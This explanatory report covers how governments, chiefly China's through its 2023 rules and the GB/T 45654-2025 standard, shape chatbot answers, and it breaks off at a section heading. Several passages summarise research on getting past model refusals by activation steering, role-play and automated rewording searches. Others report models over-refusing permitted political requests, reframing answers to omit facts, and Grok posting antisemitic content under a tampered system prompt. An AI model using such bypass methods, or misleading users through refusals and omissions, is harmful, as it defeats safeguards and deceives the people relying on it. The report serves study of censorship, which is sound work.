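# Government Control of What AI Models Say: Required Answers, Forbidden Topics and the Fear of a Hostile Government

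## What does it mean for a government to control an AI model's answers?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and it is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. A few companies build the models that most people use, and they decide much of what those models will and will not write. Governments can intervene in those decisions. China does so by law, and in the United States at least one state official has threatened to investigate a company over a chatbot's answer.

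A directed answer is an answer, slant or refusal that a model gives because a government required it or pressed for it. If two chatbots give the same sentence about an election, but one company chose the wording freely and a ministry demanded it of the other, only the second chatbot's sentence is a directed answer. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* uses the narrower idea of censorship, which it defines as restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out under regulatory compulsion. This definition leaves out informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister's office. It also concerns the exclusion of information, whereas a government may also want a model to assert something.

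Suppose a user asks whether last year's presidential election in Maravia, an invented country, was fair. The electoral commission gave the president 52 percent. Two observer missions reported missing tally sheets in the north, and the constitutional court dismissed the opposition's complaint without hearing witnesses. The chatbot could produce any of these replies:

| Kind of reply | What the user reads |
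|---|---|
| Full answer | "The commission gave the president 52 percent. Two observer missions reported missing tally sheets in the north, and the court dismissed the opposition's complaint without hearing witnesses. Nobody has established whether the missing sheets would have changed the result." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about elections. Is there something else you would like to know?" |
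| Reframing | "Maravia elects its president every five years. An electoral commission runs the vote, and turnout last year was 71 percent, the highest since 1994." |
| Official line | "Yes. The president won a free and fair election. Claims of fraud come from foreign-funded groups that want to destabilise the country." |

Reframing means giving a reply that seems to answer the question but omits information, deflects, or substitutes an official account, which is the bluntest form. Unlike a refusal, a reframed reply doesn't show the user that something is missing, and every sentence in it may be true.

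Real replies resemble the invented ones. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". In the tests for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, three Chinese chatbots praised "whole-process people's democracy", the Communist Party's own phrase, as superior to Western systems. The US government's chatbot, America.gov, answered on its launch day in September 2026 that official assessments of the 2020 election had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it answered the same question by saying that it does not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". Anyone who first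 visited that day would have seen only what looked like an ordinary refusal. It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and the chatbot continued to contradict President Trump about inflation.

Users also cannot rely on a chatbot's own account of why it refused. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to advise on content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers against various leaders. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused a request for a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, explaining, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But the same model wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts for each.

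Asking governments has not revealed much either. The Board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It wanted to know, among other things, whether they had asked AI companies to make models produce or withhold specific information, or promote or avoid particular opinions. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that none supplied the information. Twelve said they held no such information or had no relevant policy, which may mean they had never made such requests. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of it.

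### How a chatbot comes to its reply

The developer first trains the model on text such as web pages, books and news. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer's computers adjust until the model predicts well which words come next. The trained model continues a text in whatever way its training text makes likely, rather than looking up facts in a list. If most of the available writing on a subject repeats one government's account, the model will probably repeat it too.

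In the next stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the weights again by supplying examples of good replies or scoring the model's own attempts. This teaches the model how to behave and what to refuse. The method works for any content, so a company that can train a model to refuse requests for nerve gas instructions can train it in the same way to refuse questions about a massacre.

System prompts and output filters can also control a model's answers without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. An output filter is separate software that blocks or deletes a reply.

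How far a restriction reaches depends on the layer it is in. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a restriction in the operator's own service affects only that service, while one in the weights is present in every copy of the model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer releases for others to run and change. Outsiders can sometimes narrow down which layer is responsible. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud providers' additional safety filters and gave every model the same short system prompt. The models still refused to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as they refused to criticise free ones, which suggests that the difference comes from training.

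### Foreign governments and one's own

"Hostile state" can mean a foreign government that influences what users abroad are told, either through its own models or by putting pressure on companies. It can also mean one's own government once political opponents run it.

Security agencies worry about foreign governments controlling what AI models say, while civil libertarians worry about their own government doing so. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists censorship in the Chinese company's models among possible risks to consumers and national security. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could plausibly encounter Chinese government narratives through chatbots without knowing that the chatbots are built on Chinese models. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute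 on AI speech*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that free expression "shouldn’t rise and fall with the party in power", with engineers reshaping their models for each new political climate.

These fears call for different defences. Someone who distrusts a foreign model can pick another, if the product discloses which model it runs on. Switching helps much less against one's own government, which has jurisdiction over all the domestic companies and may be a large customer of theirs. Citizens of a democracy can, however, sue their government and vote it out, which foreign users cannot do. The domestic danger can also arise quickly, because an election can give the same legal powers to people whom half the country distrusts.

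### The routes to an answer

The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human-rights groups, sorts government interventions in AI into "hard" and "soft" governance, investment, procurement and informal interventions. Where the aim is to shape answers, a government has roughly six routes:

- It can pass a binding law that tells companies what their models must or must not produce.
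- It can set purchasing conditions, so that a company wanting government contracts has to adjust its model.
- It can use consumer-protection enforcement and treat a slanted answer as deception, as the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), has proposed in the United States.
- It can apply informal pressure, or jawboning, in which an official asks, complains or threatens without issuing a formal order.
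- It can run its own chatbot and write the instructions itself.
- It can influence the text from which models learn, since state-coordinated media (news and commentary that a government writes, scripts or directs) turns up in training data and can shift political answers, as UC San Diego explains in its summary of a 2026 study in *Nature*.

One act can combine several of these. Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent a letter threatening to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey framed the answer as consumer misrepresentation but, according to FIRE, never sued. Any effect the letter had came through informal pressure.

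### What falls outside, and why people dispute the borders

Many slanted answers involve no government. When the Oversight Board asked for a yes or no answer on whether the president of Turkey had done a good job, xAI's Grok 4 Fast answered "No", and Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it could not give a simple yes or no. Overall, the ten models refused to give political opinions 41 percent of the time, whether or not the country in question punishes criticism. The Board infers that developers' own choices probably explain most of the variation. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* reaches a similar view, arguing that companies train on much the same text, so differences on political topics must owe a lot to design.

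A company's own slant is hard to separate from its anticipation of what a government wants. As Liu and colleagues describe, a developer that faces penalties for letting too much through, and none for blocking too much, will block more than the law asks. The company chose those extra refusals, but only because of the law, so it makes sense to count them as directed by the government. It is harder to classify a company's flattery of a government that has passed no law and made no demand.

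Ordinary safety refusals are meant to prevent harm, whichever government the request concerns. In the Board's tests, models refused requests for content about violence against the authorities at nearly the same rate for permissive countries (94 percent) and restrictive ones (92 percent). In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate political refusals by reducing each pointed prompt to its topic and asking only whether the model could answer questions about it. They count a refusal here as censorship because nobody has yet requested anything harmful. But a badly tuned, over-cautious model could also refuse, so the method detects political sensitivity but doesn't show that a government caused it.

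Laws against child sexual abuse material complicate the definition of "directed answer", since models refuse to produce such material partly because governments require it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) explains that speech American law leaves unprotected, such as fraud, extortion and child pornography, stays unprotected when it comes from AI. Sunstein contrasts bans on such speech, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, with viewpoint discrimination, in which a government favours or penalises speech for the opinion it expresses. China's draft rules of 2023, which would have barred negative statements about the nation's leaders, are a clear example of viewpoint discrimination. "Directed answer" therefore excludes neutral bans on criminal content and applies where a government steers what a model produces about politics, history or other public questions.

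Governments can blur that line by putting political material under headings that few people oppose. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's annual survey, describes a Chinese draft regulation on information "harmful" to minors. The regulation's list of such information largely follows the Communist Party's account of its own rule. Authorities in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí used a law that covers AI-generated disinformation to detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

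Official pressure sometimes corrects a plain mistake. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, the top election officials of five US states complained to Elon Musk that the Grok chatbot on X had given out false ballot deadlines. X then made Grok point users to Vote.gov before responding to election questions. Grok's answer meets the definition of a directed answer because the company changed it under pressure from officials, even though few voters would object to the change. ChatGPT also carries voting information, which Democracy Works compiles with election officials, and it may help voters about as much. But OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) presents this as the company's own project, so it is not directed.

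The FTC's proposal has caused a more heated dispute. The agency would treat undisclosed ideological steering of a model as deception, and it sees this as protecting users from companies that slant their models' answers. Critics reply that the government would then decide which answers are slanted. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) warns of a "Federal Truth Commission". Free Press, a group usually on the other side of American politics, also calls the plan an attempt to police speech in *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the FTC's premise speculative but finds a real problem in the refusals that the Oversight Board measured.

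Control is also harder to define when a government influences models unintentionally. A government that censors its newspapers for domestic reasons may "inadvertently" shape the text from which models learn, according to CSMaP, a research centre on media and politics at NYU. This is influence but not direction, because no official has asked an AI company for anything. It becomes direction if the government plants the text with models in mind.

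### Chatbots beside newspapers and search engines

Much of this is old censorship applied to AI models. States have long left censorship to private companies, including search engines and social networks. Some people have always got around it, too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on friction, which holds that making information harder to find deters many people, even though determined ones still find it. A chatbot user who doubts an answer can still open a newspaper or try another chatbot.

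People are less likely to suspect government control in a chatbot's answers than in other media, however. A newspaper prints the same text for all its readers, and rivals can compare it with their own, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person. Liu and colleagues note that researchers can find and count deleted posts on a social network, but only the user who receives a chatbot's refusal sees it. Chatbots also often blend their sources into a single answer, while a search engine names the sites it lists. In Fortune (2026), the *Nature* study's researchers describe this blending as "effectively laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text".

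People also use chatbots to draft, translate and organise, so a restriction can affect work that newspaper censorship never did. In the Board's tests, most models refused requests for protest flyers more often than requests for satirical poems.

Control over a model's answers can also affect many people, because hundreds of millions use these models and one model may run a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer service and an independent writing app. A social network that receives a repressive order can block a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere, but a model may apply one country's laws to users in another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, when it refused to make a flyer for a tester in Australia.

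Control over a model is less complete than an editor's control over a page, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The Board sent each prompt five times for this reason, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a protest flyer against Japan's then prime minister in three of the five attempts. A censor can keep a story out of a newspaper altogether, but pressure on a model changes how many of the people who ask will get the full answer, unless a filter catches every reply.

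## How can a model be made to give the answers a government wants?

A company can shape a model's answers at five points: the training text, post-training, the system prompt, the documents the model looks up before it answers, and the filters that check questions and replies. A government can specify the result it wants and let the company decide how to achieve it. Changes at these points differ in cost, speed and visibility, and only some restrictions remain in a model that other people download.

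| Point | Cost | Time to change | What outsiders can see | In a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Very high, because the developer must train the model again | Months | Little, unless the developer publishes the text | Yes |
| Post-training | Low for one topic, higher for many | Days to weeks | Only what testing brings out | Yes |
| System prompt | Almost nothing | Minutes | Nothing, unless the operator publishes it or it leaks | No |
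| Retrieved documents | Low | Minutes to hours | The sources the chatbot cites, but not those it never received | No |
| Filters | Low, plus some computing for each check | Minutes to hours | A deleted reply is obvious, while a blocked question looks like an ordinary refusal | No |

A full answer to the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" would include the fact that Chinese troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters. A change at each of the five points could keep that fact from the user in a different way.

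### Training text

A developer could try to remove every account of the killings from the training data. The model might then describe the square's monuments or guess, and rewording the question would not bring out facts it had never learned.

Removing a topic from the training data would be the most thorough form of control, but it is very hard. Training text covers much of the public web, and a famous event turns up in memoirs, film reviews and histories of other countries. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, consider it extremely challenging to remove a topic or viewpoint completely. They studied a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that refused 92 percent of a set of sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Once they suppressed the refusals, they found that the model contained a good deal of information about these subjects, including opposing views. Adding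 text is easier than removing it, which is why state-coordinated media in training data matters, but added text only changes the balance of the training data.

### Post-training

Post-training leaves most of the knowledge in place and changes what the model does with it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined the internal numbers that open-weight models compute as they read a question. A simple classifier trained on those numbers for five sensitive Chinese subjects could usually recognise questions about a sixth. It was almost perfect even on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, an American model. The political content was also detectable in Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, yet that model refused none of the English questions. Frank concludes that models easily pick up the category "politically sensitive", and that post-training determines whether they then answer, refuse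 or reframe.

For the Tiananmen question, a developer could train the model on examples of refusals or of the official account, and may not need many. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. When they asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan, it gave censored answers to 191. Its mathematics and science scores barely changed, so a customer who cared only about general ability would have had no reason to notice the censorship.

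Covering many subjects in a large model takes more work. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese company Huawei and Zhejiang University had used 1,000 of Huawei's chips to retrain DeepSeek's R1 model. Huawei said the new version was "nearly 100 percent successful" against politically sensitive content, toxic speech, incitement to crime and other problems, and lost less than 1 percent in performance. DeepSeek apparently had no part in the project. Because R1's weights are open, others can add restrictions as well as remove them.

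### Controls outside the weights

A system prompt is much quicker to change. An operator could add a sentence telling the model to describe the events of 1989 as the Chinese government does, and the next user would get the new answer. The Grok incidents of 2025 show how quickly such changes take effect and how badly they can go wrong. Grok's developer, xAI, was responsible for those changes, and no government is known to have asked for them.

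On 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt for Grok's replies on X. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the subject.

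xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. The company admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It then published Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

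Publication did not prevent another failure. In July 2025 xAI gave Grok new instructions, including one not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. The company withdrew the instructions and said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours.

A system prompt accompanies every message, so an instruction about one subject can affect answers about any other. For example, a clumsily worded instruction about 1989 might show up in answers about Beijing's architecture. Users may also learn of the instruction by asking the model, as they did with Grok in May.

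A government could also influence a model's answers less visibly, through the documents it retrieves. Many chatbots search the web or a private collection and give the results to the model with the user's question. If the search returned only Chinese state media on Tiananmen, a model with no restrictions of its own could summarise those pages accurately and still mislead the user, and the links would make the reply look well supported. xAI described a similar effect in its account of the July incident, saying that Grok had echoed extremist posts in the threads it was answering.

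Filters act before or after the model writes. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the filters in the company's hosted service. Software compared each user's message with a list of keywords and sent any conversation with a match to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards. If DeepSeek-V3 found a violation, the service retracted the reply. Most of the standards cover topics such as crime, privacy and abusive language, but one requires replies to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". That standard is broad enough for the company to enforce a new political rule without retraining R1.

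Users could watch the DeepSeek app delete its own answers. In January 2025, Meyer (2025) described in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* asking the app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The app began to type out information about the massacre, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else.

On DeepSeek's 1,120 test questions about discrimination, crime and other harms, the filter raised the share of rejected requests from 5.6 to 27.3 percent and cut the share of unsafe replies from 25.2 to 8.5 percent. The questions did not cover political censorship as a category, so these figures measure the filter's general strength. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter, and the paper advises developers to build a similar filter for their own services.

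### Where the censorship sits in DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before giving a final answer. DeepSeek released its weights in January 2025, which let outsiders examine the model apart from the company's app. Naseh and colleagues wanted to isolate censorship peculiar to R1, so they collected questions on subjects that Chinese censors had deleted from the internet. They discarded any that three American models treated as harmful and kept those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English.

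The local model usually skipped its reasoning on these questions. In 97 percent of cases it went straight to a stock passage favourable to China, and in the rest it refused to answer. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had been part of China's "sacred territory" since ancient times. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it replied that it could not answer. The restriction must be in the weights, because no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected a model run locally.

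Naseh and colleagues also found that the official chatbots added a second layer of censorship, blocking many questions that the models answered when run locally. The contrast was sharpest for QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, which clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran it themselves but was much stricter online. Alibaba seems to have restricted that model mainly through its online service, whereas DeepSeek restricted both the service and the weights. The two layers can also block different things. When Meyer asked the app almost the same question that the local model refused, R1 began to answer before the filter stopped it.

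DeepSeek-V3 was trained from the same base model as R1 but censored only 13 percent of the questions. Some of this gap exists because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 failed. But the two models share their original training text, which suggests that the difference in censorship arose in post-training.

When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The English rate cannot serve as a baseline because it is 100 percent by design: the set included only questions that R1 censored in English. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the developers may have put less effort into some languages than others.

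Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, removed almost all of the censorship. DeepSeek released six models that it had distilled from R1 using about 800,000 examples. They censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the questions, and when Meyer ran one of them on a laptop, it answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre. DeepSeek's examples most likely contained very few censored answers, since the Taiwan experiment shows that a small model readily learns to censor when its training examples include such answers.

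Whether R1 censored a subject also depended on the task. It showed no sign of censorship when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate nearly 2,000 articles that censors had deleted, or a set of Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. R1 would summarise an article about the massacre for a user who supplied one, even though it would not answer a direct question about what happened.

R1's answers may also omit information that appears in its reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two on 99 heavily censored topics and found that the reasoning nearly always contained more words related to the question than the answer did. This is consistent with deliberate omission but doesn't prove it, since reasoning tends to be long and to repeat the question whatever the subject.

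### Why fine control is hard

The available methods are not precise enough to make a model avoid one massacre and discuss all other history freely, as a government may want. In the Taiwan experiment, the added examples also made the model censor other Chinese topics, and it began to skip its reasoning on some science questions. García-Ferrero and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to make a model refuse questions about politics anywhere in the world. They could raise refusals of these questions from 25 percent to nearly 50 percent with little effect on other requests, and to 72 percent with a modest effect. When they tried to reach 100 percent, the model also refused most ordinary requests.

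A model's refusals can be too broad even if it can distinguish between criticising a government and mobilising people. Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models for help with political activity and found that they refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When three of the models were asked only to classify such requests, they correctly labelled 95 percent as not mobilising people. Their training had not made them use this distinction when they were asked for help.

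Rewording a request can also get past a restriction. Huawei's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to 40 percent when testers disguised their requests through role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. Liu and colleagues used an automated search, with up to 64 attempts per request, and got Chinese models to answer 74.5 percent of the English requests they had at first refused. These requests sought help with authoritarian politics rather than information about censored history, and the researchers treat the result as preliminary. Few ordinary users would try 64 versions of a question, so even an imperfect restriction makes answers harder to get.

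Control also varies between languages, and it isn't always stricter in Chinese. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of Frank's questions accurately and in detail in English, but in Chinese it refused some about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found the reverse on Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, suspects that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. Ten questions are too few to support that, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty. Language can also affect the form of control. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Chinese models deflected in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

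American developers face the same difficulty when politicians ask them to remove a slant. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Roose, in *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, that controlling a model's many subtle answers is "a leading-edge technical problem", and that the results often depend on how a few earlier decisions interact. Developers have no single setting that would make a model neutral or loyal if a law required it.

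### What newer methods have changed

Researchers can now change some of this behaviour without retraining the model. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and certain patterns in those numbers are associated with refusing to answer. Activation steering strengthens or weakens such a pattern while the model is running, without changing what the model knows.

The method can reduce political refusals while leaving others mostly intact, at least in a large model. García-Ferrero and colleagues steered a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, and its refusals of sensitive questions about Chinese politics fell from 92 to 24 percent. It still refused 99 of 100 plainly harmful requests, but its score on an engineering test fell from 77 to 68 percent. In two smaller models, with 4 billion parameters each, political refusals fell to about a third, but one model then refused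 only 55 percent of the harmful requests and the other 78 percent. The researchers think small models store different kinds of refusal in much the same way, so weakening one weakens the rest.

Frank's measurements partly support this separation, though they come from small models. In four of five models, the pattern for political sensitivity was almost unrelated to the one for harmful requests. In the fifth, Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, the two overlapped heavily for one set of political questions and much less for a broader set. Even when the patterns are separate, removing the political one can cause errors. When Frank removed it from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but began to make up history, in some replies replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor.

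Developers may now be able to remove political refusals from large models without making the models dangerous, which weakens one defence of keeping those refusals. But being able to change political refusals separately would also help a government that wanted more of them. A company could add them and leave the model's other behaviour largely unchanged, provided it did not steer the model too strongly. Since steering happens while the model runs, an operator could in principle set a different level for each country.

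Reframing can also replace refusal altogether. Frank asked successive Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. The version from April 2025 refused four, while two versions from February 2026 refused none. Over the same period, the average score for slant towards the Communist Party's account rose from 4.8 to the maximum of 5. The sample is small and a single AI judge scored the replies, but it rated the newest models' replies to the same kind of question about American history as neutral.

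## Which governments already tell AI companies what models may say?

Since 2023, China's government has openly told AI companies what their models may say, through binding rules, a filing system and a technical standard with pass marks. Demands by other governments are harder to document, and freedom-of-information requests in five countries revealed almost nothing.

### The 2023 rules

Seven Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the country's main rules on generative AI in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. The English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, has 24 articles.

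Article 4 requires those who provide or use generative AI to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve virtues, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. These are too vague to tell an engineer what to block, but the article also lists prohibited content. Many of the prohibitions, such as those on terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, would be familiar in other countries. The article also prohibits incitement to overturn the socialist system and content "harming the nation's image". It makes no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of a massacre could break the rule. Article 5 encourages content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting".

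Article 9 makes a company responsible for its model's replies as their producer, even though no employee wrote them. A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. It must also act against users who do something illegal with the service, for example by suspending their access, and report them. Inspectors can ask how the company chose and labelled its training data and how its algorithms work. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

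The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so companies and universities can develop and use models internally without following them. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably includes blocking. The Measures don't require a Chinese company to restrict what it tells users abroad, but a restriction that the company trains into the model's weights will also affect those users.

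### Filing a model with the regulator

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. That phrase is broad enough to cover any popular chatbot. According to the Chinese lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the provider of a generative AI product must file its algorithm with the central CAC and the service with the CAC's provincial office.

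By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the second kind of filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and features had gone through a simpler registration with local offices because they use a model that is already on file. Every app must display its model's name and a filing or registration number, so an official who sees a forbidden answer in any app can trace it to the model behind it. A filed model's restrictions also apply in every app that uses it.

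### From socialist values to pass marks

The Measures do not explain how a company can check that its model upholds socialist values. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical criteria for doing so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended, not compulsory. But its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble persuading the regulator that its model was safe.

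The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of socialist core values, worded almost the same as in Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

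| Material | Minimum size | Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No minimum | 4,000 items by hand, plus 10 percent of the data by software | 96 percent clean by hand, 98 percent by software |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | None, but the company must update it weekly | None |
| Questions that may draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of replies free of every risk |
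| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 percent |

The two refusal rates appear only in an appendix provided "for reference". The main text contains the 90 percent requirement and a general rule on refusals. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and it must answer all others.

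### How a company would pass

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot that works in Chinese and English. Before it collects training text from a website or dataset, it must sample the source and reject the whole source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. A news site that often criticised the government could exceed the limit, and the company would then have to exclude all its articles, including sports reports and recipes. After collection, the company must sample each source again and filter the text that remains. If it uses foreign text, which here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, it must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text.

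In post-training, the company can teach the model with examples its staff have labelled for safety. At least one reviewer must approve each of these examples. Staff who label data also need training in the relevant laws and must pass an assessment before they start.

Whoever carries out the assessment must then write the test questions and the rules for judging replies, because the standard contains no samples. One question for the model to refuse might be "Write a leaflet urging people in Xinjiang to declare independence." Two for it to answer might be "How does China choose its president?" and "What did the soldier Huang Jiguang do in the Korean War?" The questions it should answer must cover nine aspects of China, including its political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

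When the company runs the tests, no more than 100 of every 1,000 replies may contain a listed risk. The model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. If it fails, the company can train it further and try again.

After launch, the company has to refresh its questions every month and repeat its assessment after each important update to the model. It must also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The standard requires enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and their duties include keeping up with national policy. Because the keyword list changes at least once a week, a new political line could reach users quickly without a change in the law.

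These duties also apply to models that run on a phone. The phone must check replies against a keyword list, keep safety logs and fetch new keywords when it goes online. People who download R1 and run it themselves don't get DeepSeek's filter, but a phone maker that follows the standard has to install a filter with the model.

### What the tests reward

A company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China, because needless refusals are limited too. This leaves Chinese users with more answers than a blanket ban would. But the refusal test only measures whether the model replies, not how much the reply leaves out.

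If a model refused to say how many people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, the refusal would count against the 5 percent limit if the question were in the permitted set. An answer that gave the death toll and the policies that caused it might count as harming the national image. A few sentences about bad weather and the hard work of local officials would pass both tests. The standard therefore gives companies a reason to replace refusals with reframing. Frank found that Qwen models stopped refusing while their slant towards the official account increased. This fits the incentive but does not show that the standard caused the change.

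The pass marks are also averages, so a model can pass while failing every question on one topic. A set of 500 permitted questions needs only 20 about history. A model that refused those 20 and answered the rest would have a refusal rate of 4 percent and could pass. Likewise, a set of 500 forbidden questions needs only 20 on separatism, so a model could answer all 20 and still refuse 96 percent of the set.

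Even if its model passes, a company must remove and report illegal content in any answer. The Measures contain no comparable duty to report needless refusals, so a company that is unsure about a question risks more by answering it than by refusing or reframing it.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. CSET doubts that its more stringent requirements are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release new models.

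### Enforcement

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. According to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the first phase, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and removed over 6 million pieces of information by early July. The campaign's targets included companies that had not filed their models and platforms with weak filters. Officials also took down nine open-source datasets, so enforcement covers training text as well as finished chatbots.

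A similar campaign in 2025 had dealt with over 3,500 AI products by June, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The later figure is four times as high, but officials may have counted differently. Neither total separates political content from fraud, missing labels and other violations, so neither can be read as a count of censored chatbots.

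Xinhua also described how companies responded. Huawei began checking in its app store whether generative AI apps had completed their filings, so an app without one may never reach Huawei phone owners. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. Zhipu built a separate model to check conversations in which a user's apparent intention reverses over several messages. This model is aimed at people who approach a forbidden request gradually, whom single-message filters tend to miss.

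Local regulators do much of the enforcement in China. Officials in Zhejiang province told companies to improve how their systems judge meaning and to test them often, while those in Guangdong supervised companies on site and summoned them for warnings. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports that regulators in Chongqing penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law.

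### Human-like chatbots and a national AI law

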